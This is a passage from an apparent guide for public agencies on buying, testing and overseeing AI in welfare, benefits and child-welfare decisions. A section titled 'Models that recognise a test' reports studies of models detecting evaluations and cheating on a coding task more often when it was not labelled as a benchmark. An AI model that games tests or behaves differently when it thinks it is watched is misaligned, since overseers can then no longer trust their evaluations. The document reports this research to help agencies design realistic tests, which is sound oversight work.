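Federal agencies have more lawyers and money than a city, but GAO found many of the same problems there. It studied 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), reading 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they show what can go wrong without showing how often it does. Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department described six areas of difficulty:

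| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding experts | VA staff buying a tool for benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Securing rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share its damage assessments |
| Buying fast enough | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Defining requirements and terms | Early contracts for Maven, a military programme that looks for possible targets in imagery, were too vague to hold suppliers to weekly deliverables |
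| Testing early and often | Officials at the federal standards agency said no universal AI tests exist yet |
| Understanding the price | One proposal would have charged the Army about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for an AI licence |

The Army calculated that licences for the whole fleet would cost more than $500 million a year, and refused to pay. It could do so because the supplier had stated a price in advance.

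Detailed requirements and testing slow a purchase down. Maven's managers skipped detailed requirements to get the technology quickly, and FEMA gave up post-award testing to meet a deadline. But an agency that always runs a two-year tender will end up with an obsolete model. Maven later found a better compromise by giving several suppliers small contracts to test their products before it committed to a large one.

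None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned from a purchase. VA tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts and retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage model confused types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

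Officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would have welcomed contract terms that another agency had already tried. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons. A small agency could do the same by writing a single page after each purchase on what it asked for, what the supplier refused and what went wrong.

### The federal rules on buying AI

In April 2025, OMB, the White House office behind the high-impact rules, issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. It applies to solicitations from October 2025 onwards, so it did not cover the contracts GAO read. Agencies must involve staff from areas such as privacy, security and civil rights when they plan a purchase. Their contracts must cover ownership of data and intellectual property, privacy, and ways to avoid dependence on one supplier. A supplier needs an agency's explicit consent to train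 its commercial models on the agency's non-public data. OMB also wants agencies to test systems with data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles real cases as closely as possible. Such testing is especially useful for a general-purpose model, because the developer may already have trained it on public tests.

A second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and applies only to language models. It carries out an order by President Trump against what he called "woke AI". Suppliers must provide models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour ideological positions. To show this, they must at least give the agency:

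- their acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model;
- a model card or similar summary of how they built and tested it;
- guidance for the people who will use it;
- a way for users to report bad answers.

An agency can ask for more, including details of training, bias tests and the supplier's built-in instructions, but OMB discourages demands for the model's weights. These disclosures are worth having, whatever one thinks of the politics. But a model card describes how a model did on general tests, and a benefits office needs to know whether the model leaves doctors' letters out of summaries. A neutrality term is also hard to enforce, since the agency and the supplier may disagree about which answers are neutral.

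GSA has gone furthest in turning such principles into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dates from March. After two rounds of comments, GSA issued a final text in late September, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the final text is a "class deviation", essentially a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. GSA has set no date for doing so.

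The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out. Its main terms would help any overseer:

- The government can run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
- It can suspend use of the model at any time.
- The supplier has seven days to report a material change that makes the output more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance.
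- The supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
- The clause overrides the supplier's own terms of service, including any that an employee accepted with a click.

The last item comes from *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. This item removes one of the main dangers of free trials, at least where the clause is in the contract. The seven-day limit is weaker, because an office that handles 400 claims a day could put 2,000 through a worse model before it heard about the change.

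Suppliers won some concessions. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. GSA then dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and now asks for "reasonable efforts" at factual answers. If GSA ends a contract because the supplier failed, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order. On a $40,000 order that is $10,000, which might not pay for retesting a replacement. A county has less bargaining power than the world's largest buyer, so it should expect weaker terms.

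### Buying from a frontier lab

A county that wanted a risk score could hire a local university or one of several firms, but few companies sell frontier models. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements for advanced AI with four of them, worth up to $200 million each. Agreements of this type are exempt from most of the normal purchasing rules, and GAO has found that using them can reduce accountability and transparency. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

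Civilian agencies got very low prices through government-wide deals that GSA announced in August 2025 under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. Taxpayers saved money, and agencies that would have waited two years for a contract could start at once. But at $1, agencies have little reason to compare suppliers or ask whether they need the product.

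The discount also ends, so an agency should ask for the full price in writing before the discounted period starts. Suppose an office of 200 people pays $1 in the first year and $30 per person per month after that. The second year costs $72,000. If only 50 people use the model regularly, the office is paying $1,440 for each of them, but those 50 may have rebuilt their work around it. For USAi, its own platform that offers agencies several companies' models, GSA chose to pay by use because it expected most employees to use the models lightly. Newer OneGov deals have end dates too. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports discounts on licences and pilots that run until September 2028.

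Large suppliers normally sell on standard terms, which include an acceptable use policy. This policy might forbid customers to use the model for purposes such as surveillance or automated decisions about benefits. The supplier and the government therefore each set limits on the other, and in 2026 the two sides fought over this in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and on 26 February it refused.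 On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model shut down unexpectedly during one. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

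Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In her view, the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but had gone far beyond that (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

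On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped a notice Congress required. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but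 Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban unless a higher court reverses it.

The government and its suppliers each have a point about who should set the limits. A government that answers to voters shouldn't have to ask a company's permission for every lawful act. But "lawful" covers a great deal when legislators have not yet dealt with a technology, and a supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason to forbid it. GSA's first draft would have let the government use a model "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June draft dropped this.

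Important limits belong in law, or at least in the contract terms the agency sets. An overseer should not rely on a supplier's policy to protect the public, because the supplier can relax it, as Anthropic did in part.

The dispute also showed how long it can take to leave a supplier. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on 11 September that classified work was still being moved. The department had several other suppliers under contract. A county with one supplier and no copies of its own instructions would find it harder to switch.

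### Deloitte's refund

An agency that buys no AI can still receive AI output from a contractor. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's employment department part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the review cited works that do not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation attributed to a judge in the Amato case, which ended Robodebt.

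In its corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, a department that pays for an independent check on an automated penalty system needs to know that the reviewers read the law.

The refund covered only the final instalment. GSA's new clause would probably not have helped, since it normally exempts AI that contractors use internally. Agencies therefore need a separate term in ordinary consultancy contracts that requires the firm to disclose any use of AI and check every citation, and to repay the fee if it fails to do so.

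### One purchase, clause by clause

Suppose a county benefits office with 150 caseworkers wants a general-purpose model to summarise claim files. It will buy access for $40,000 a year through a reseller, a company that packages a frontier model with other software. It could ask for these terms:

| Clause | Past failure it answers | Could a small agency get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The office owns its inputs and outputs and can share them with auditors and other agencies; nobody trains on them | FEMA could not share its damage assessments | Mostly. Big suppliers' business terms usually rule out training by default |
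| The office and its chosen testers can run their own cases at any time and publish the results | FEMA could not require testing after the award | Yes for its own tests. The supplier may resist publication |
| The supplier warrants its written answers about performance | 21 of 39 FactSheets gave no results | From the reseller, probably. From the frontier lab, unlikely |
| Auditors can see logs, incident reports and the reseller's instructions to the model | Agencies in the Brauneis and Goodman study lacked basic facts about their systems | Yes for logs and instructions. No for weights or training data |
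| New AI features stay off until the office approves them | GSA received a chatbot it had not asked for | Often, as a software setting |
| The supplier gives notice before replacing the model, with time to test the new one | No well-known scandal yet | Partly. The office can choose a fixed version and follow published retirement dates |
| The use policy cannot change during the contract without the office's consent | The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses | Unlikely, but the office can read the policy and compare it with its task list |
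| The supplier states the full price now and caps later increases | The Army's quote came to over $500 million a year | Yes for the price. The cap depends on competition |
| The office can export its instructions, logs and test cases, and gets 90 days' service after it gives notice | The Pentagon needed more than 180 days to leave Claude | Yes, especially from a reseller that offers several models |

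*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) makes a good case for the sixth row. A retirement date is of little use to an office that has no time to test the replacement. GSA's clause combines notice of a model change, access to the replacement, and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

If the office can win only a few of these terms, it should insist on those covering testing, logs and exit. Its own tests can reveal poor performance that the supplier's warranties don't cover, and a workable exit lets it respond to a price rise or a change of policy. If the supplier refuses all three, the office can still use the model for notices about opening hours, but should not use it on claim files.

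Small agencies can also buy together. If a large city has already negotiated audit rights, its neighbours can use a piggyback contract to get the same terms without their own lawyer, though this becomes a way around review if nobody reads the contract. The GovAI Coalition's members could put more pressure on a frontier lab together than alone. Each agency would still need to check that the shared terms fit its own use, because a contract written for drafting emails may contain nothing about claimants.

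### What carries over

Whether an agency buys a risk score or a chatbot, it needs rights to its data and the right to test the product, audit it and leave the contract cleanly. It should secure these rights before staff depend on the product, and record what it learned for the next buyer.

If an agency reviews only purchases above a set cost, it will miss general-purpose models that arrive through free trials, $1 offers or new features in a software update. The review should start when staff want to use a model on people's files. The contract also has to cover what happens if the supplier replaces the model or limits how the agency can use it.

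A city that commissioned a risk score could demand the code, the training data and a list of the variables, and find another developer if the first one refused. Hardly any agency can get this information from a frontier lab, and a reseller may not have it. So the agency has to judge the model by testing it on its own cases.

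## Testing the system against the process it would replace

Once an agency has the right to test a product, it needs a baseline to compare the results with. Few agencies have one, because few have measured how well their caseworkers perform. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' performance while building Smart Check, the welfare model it cancelled in 2023.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures quoted in the Pulitzer Center account. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening and send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them. The city projected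 savings of €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as total assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone above 0.56. They left out gender, nationality and age, although they knew that other facts could stand in for these.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's help, found two weaknesses in the training data. The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted its staff interpreted subjectively. More than half of the training files also carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their normal work. A model trained on such files will tend to predict far more errors than occur in practice.

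### The first results, and the caseworkers' own

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. If 1,000 women apply and the model wrongly flags 50, the share for women is 5%. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that it should fall on every group at the same rate.

It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

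The city also applied the measure to its caseworkers, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, in the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men | Women |

The city knew that its model was unfair to migrants, but only the figures for caseworkers showed that keeping the old process would be unfair to women and Dutch nationals. Any agency that keeps records of past investigations can run the same comparison, even without a model.

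However, nobody fully investigated the people whom neither the model nor the caseworkers suspected, so an error that both missed counted as a correct result in the comparison. The city could have measured these misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications, though that would have meant bothering some people only to test the process.

### Reweighting

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some files count more than others in fitting the model. Among the investigation-worthy files, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the sound files, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and facts that tend to go with a migrant background.

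This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had grown. Hans de Zwart, the city's outside adviser, warned that a model could pass a test on nationality and still treat migrant women unfairly. An agency can't test every such combination because the groups soon become too small.

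### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

In a pilot this small, a difference of 22% could be chance. If 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women (11%) and 72 of the men (9%), the women's rate would be 22% higher. But with the usual 95% margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 points against women to 1 point against men. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 2 points, the city would have needed about 7,000 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have been roughly enough.

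The model's designers may also have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from the 2021 applicants. Lighthouse Reports could not identify the cause either.

### Two accounts of whether it worked

According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists reported that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right people. If the journalists are right, the model must have wrongly flagged more people than the old method did.

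The city and the journalists may have been counting different things. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applications and been right about half of them, and the model flagged 200 and was right about 52%. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 50% to 48%, but the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 56 to 96. Also, according to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application to see whether it deserved an investigation. If the city counted false positives after that check and the journalists counted them before it, both could be right.

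Neither explanation is certain, and the pilot's design makes it hard to be more certain. The Pulitzer Center account describes a human reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. A human review would not be an independent baseline if the officer already knew what the model had flagged. Sending a random half of the applications through the old process would have given the city a direct answer.

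According to the technical account, the model flagged so many people because its threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for a population with far fewer errors than the training files. Raising the threshold would have been easy but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

After cancelling the model, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city stopped the model because it could not rule out discrimination, yet the biases it had measured in its caseworkers were evidence of discrimination too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

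### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a much larger model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and the training data, which the city disclosed by accident.

The developers of Rotterdam's model had written a script to check whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city also says that it suspended the model because similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove, but by then the model had been choosing people for years.

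The journalists tested the model by scoring two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. Using the same method, they found that people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

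These figures show what affected the model's scores, but not whether the scores were correct, because the city would not release the results of the investigations. For some groups, the training data was too sparse to support any conclusion. Age was the most important input, and being young raised the score, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880.

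Rotterdam evaluated its model and found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so if "better" refers to the share of flags that were right, about 32% of the model's flags were right. The city did not compare the model with its caseworkers.

### Why two fairness measures can disagree

Amsterdam's measure is one of dozens, and a model that passes one can fail another. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and errors are more common in group A's applications. In both groups, the model catches 80% of applications with errors and wrongly flags 10% of those without.

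| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 23% | 53% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 7% | 9% |

Honest applicants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, so the tool is fair as measured by its false positive rate. But more than half of the flags in group B are wrong, which makes the tool unfair to that group by that measure. To cut the share of wrong flags in group B to 23% while still catching the same 80 errors, the tool could wrongly flag only about 23 people there. An honest person in group A would then be roughly four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B.

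When the true rate of errors differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot give both the same false positive rate, the same false discovery rate and the same share of errors caught, however well it is programmed. Smart Check's first model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. It flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were sound, compared with 26% of Dutch ones. But among those it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch.

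The best measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to a home visit, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures an honest person's risk of being flagged. If officials treat a flag as evidence, it should be equally reliable for everyone, so the false discovery rate matters more. Elected politicians should choose the measure in public, before anyone sees the results, because afterwards a supplier can nearly always find some measure on which its product looks fair.

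### Choosing the right target with a general-purpose model

An agency no longer needs to hire a developer to build a risk score, because an analyst can ask a general-purpose model to write one. The model's output then determines things that developers used to decide, including what the score predicts.

Past decisions often distort the records. Suppose 100 similar families were reported to a child-abuse hotline. The office investigated and helped 80 of them, and 8 of those were reported again. It ignored the calls about the other 20, and 10 of those were reported again. Overall, 18% of the families were reported again. But the hotline worker needs to know the risk if the office ignores the call, which is 50%. A tool trained on all the records would rate such families as fairly safe because the office's help had lowered the overall rate.

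*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic detect this problem. The researchers asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. Each request described the data and included ten example rows. The researchers tried seven versions of the guidance, from none to a full specification of the method, and repeated every request 30 times. Another model graded the 9,240 responses without running the code, and in checks its grades almost always matched a researcher's.

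The table gives the share of responses with code that predicted the right thing.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |

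The newer models can clearly solve the problem, but without a prompt they often don't. They did best on the job-training data, which is famous among economists, so they may have learned the right approach from published work. In 57% of the unguided child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem and then wrote code that ignored it. Most of those responses included a warning, which helps only if the analyst reads and understands it. In an Anthropic study cited by Zhang and Coston, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour.

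The usual fix is to train the system only on cases where the office did not step in. This works if the records contain every important factor in the original decision. If hotline workers ignored calls for reasons they never wrote down, the 20 ignored families are not a good guide to the other 80. Someone who knows the office has to judge whether the records are complete enough.

A model that summarises files has no target variable, but the agency can still test it for the wrong thing. Staff tend to rate summaries on how clear and pleasant they are to read. For a disability claim, the agency should test whether a caseworker who uses the summary reaches the right decision.

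### Repeating and rewording

Because a general-purpose model's output varies between runs, testers have to work out how many times to run each file. If a model omits the decisive letter from 10% of its summaries of a particular file, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Testers would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of unreliability by giving 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The weakest models' scores fell much further.

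The researchers built the set from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates may not match those on an office's own files. The gap between the two scores is more useful, because a supplier that reports 97% accuracy from single tries has not shown that its product will handle a given claimant's file correctly every time. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters to any office whose files include scanned forms or photographs.

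The journalists' method in Rotterdam also works well here. A tester can copy a claim file, change only the claimant's name from Dutch to Turkish, and compare 20 summaries of each version. The same approach can show whether the model is sensitive to the order of the documents, a spelling mistake in a letter or a rewording of the office's instructions. None of these should change which evidence the summary includes.

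### A contract-review tool at Veterans Affairs

Agencies should test separately whether a document's position in the file affects the system's output. In 2025 an engineer on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about four pages, and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also invented contract values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands.

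Because of the cut-off, nothing after the fourth page of a contract could keep it off the list of candidates for cancellation. The instructions also left the model to work out which services veterans need, which is a decision for officials who answer to Congress. Nobody had to approve either choice as policy, because both looked like details of a computer program. People still reviewed the list before cancelling anything, but the untested instructions had determined which contracts were on it.

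An afternoon of testing would probably have exposed both faults. The engineer could have taken 20 contracts whose value and purpose the department already knew, moved the sentence about patient care to different pages, and checked whether the answer changed. A benefits office can run the same test by placing a doctor's letter on page 3, then page 30, then page 58 of a 60-page file.

### Models that recognise a test

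Large language models, unlike risk scores, can often distinguish a tester's file from a real applicant's. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which has two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real-world use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

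Whether models can recognise a test when asked is a separate question from whether they behave differently as a result, and the evidence on the second is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents that ran into warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a good deal.

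In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one coding task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line hardly changed the previous version's cheating rate. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because it seemed to recognise the test.

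Most of this research concerns agents that could cheat or break a rule. A model that summarises disability claims has less to gain by behaving well only during tests, so the risk that it will do so is probably small. The risk is larger for an agent that can close a case or skip a required check.

Agencies can easily reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Testers should use real closed files, with the office's normal instructions and software, because an invented file about "Jane Sample" with one suspicious letter in it looks like a test. They can also borrow a check from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often the model's output mentioned being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. If such mentions are much more common in the tests, the tests are unrealistic. A model may still recognize a test without mentioning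 it, so the office also has to check a random sample of real cases after launch and see whether the error rate matches the one found in testing.

### A test plan for one use

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to summarise disability claim files for its caseworkers. It could test the model in two stages, starting with closed files so that early mistakes harm nobody.

| Part of the plan | Closed files | Live trial |
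|---|---|---|
| Sample | 860 files: 430 about mental illness and 430 about physical illness | 860 new claims, split at random |
| Baseline | What the original caseworker's notes covered | Caseworkers who get the file without a summary |
| Errors counted | Decisive evidence left out, facts invented or changed, slanted wording | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals, counted separately |
| Groups compared | The two kinds of illness, plus names swapped in copied files | The same two kinds of illness, as a warning sign only |
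| Safeguard | No effect on claimants | A specialist reads the whole file before any refusal goes out |

The sample size comes from a standard formula. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates that the office wants to tell apart, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference it needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / (*a* − *b*)²

files in each group. For rates of 5% and 10%, that is about 430. Telling 6% from 9% takes about 1,200. Small groups therefore need a deliberately larger share of the sample, since a random draw might include only 20 claimants who wrote in another language.

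In the first stage, specialists read each closed file and list the evidence that could change the result, before seeing any summary. At 45 minutes a file, this takes 645 hours, or about four weeks for four people. They then check one summary of every file against its list. They also check 20 summaries of each of 50 files to see how much the output varies. Comparing the summaries with old case notes is a little unfair to the caseworkers, who may have considered things they never wrote down. This is one reason for the live trial.

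The live trial sends half of the claims to caseworkers with the summary and half to caseworkers without it. Specialists who don't know which half a claim came from then judge the decisions. The office should count wrong refusals separately from wrong approvals, because a combined error count could hide the fact that a tool saves money by wrongly refusing sick people.

Before the first run, the office writes down when it will stop, and someone outside the project signs it:

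- The tool does not go live if its summaries leave out decisive evidence more often than the caseworkers' notes did, or if the rates for the two kinds of illness differ by more than five points.
- The live trial pauses at once if a specialist finds a refusal based on an invented fact.
- The office compares the two halves only at the midpoint and the end. If it looked every day and acted on the first striking result, chance would often decide.
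- If the result is still unclear at the end, the office may extend the trial once, by a number of claims fixed in advance. After that the tool stays off.

No trial can prove that two groups have exactly the same error rate, so an office that demands such proof will reject every tool while keeping caseworkers who have never faced the same test. Amsterdam's condition, that the city must be able to rule out discrimination, had this flaw. The five-point limit may look like permission to discriminate, but people can debate it in advance, and the office can apply it to its caseworkers as well.

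A small town can't spend 645 hours testing one use of the model. It could share the closed-file test with neighbouring towns that handle similar claims and use the same model and instructions. It would then need to run only a small trial itself. If it can't manage that, it should use the model only for work where readers will notice a mistake.

### What carries over

Before an agency replaces an existing process with an AI system, it should test both on the same cases, using the same fairness measure. It should choose that measure, and decide what result would make it stop the replacement, before it sees any figures. This applies to a tool that writes summaries as much as to one that scores fraud risk.

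Testers of a general-purpose model have to run each case several times, vary details that shouldn't matter, and make the test look like ordinary work. They are testing the model together with the office's instructions and software, so they have to repeat at least part of the test whenever any of these changes.

Amsterdam could have flagged fewer people by raising a threshold, and the journalists in Rotterdam could trace a score back to each of its 315 inputs. An office that uses Claude or GPT to summarise files can do neither. If the summaries leave out too much, the office can change the instructions or the model and test again, or stop using AI for that task.

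## Making caseworker review and override work

Even a well-tested system gets some cases wrong. Agencies usually respond that a human makes the final decision. US federal rules require suitable human oversight of high-impact uses, and laws in many places promise people a human reviewer. But a reviewer helps only if they notice the mistakes and feel able to act on them. Researchers have probably studied this most closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

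### How Allegheny County's tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. Staff on its child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of the total, a caseworker known as a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Staff use the tool only for these discretionary decisions.

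The screener reads the allegation, looks up the family's records in the county's data warehouse, and runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The inputs include earlier child-welfare reports, court and jail records, and birth records. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering 5% of the children in the developers' test data. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, but courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score.

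The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which officials and a court decide. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is the outcome the county cares about. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the score more accurately in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

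The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. The cut-offs have changed over the years. These date from October 2019:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | "High Risk Protocol", with no number | Investigate | A supervisor, who must explicitly approve closing the report |
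| All scores 12 or lower, and all children 7 or older | "Low Risk Protocol", with no number | Do not investigate | The screener, without a supervisor's special approval |
| All others | The highest score | None | Nobody needs to, because there is no default |

The American Civil Liberties Union's audit *The Devil is in the Details* uses a hypothetical family to show the effect of combining children's risk scores. The children are 5, 10 and 15 years old, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Someone has reported a concern about the five-year-old, but the household gets the high-risk label because of the 15-year-old's score, and the screener cannot tell from the label which child it came from.

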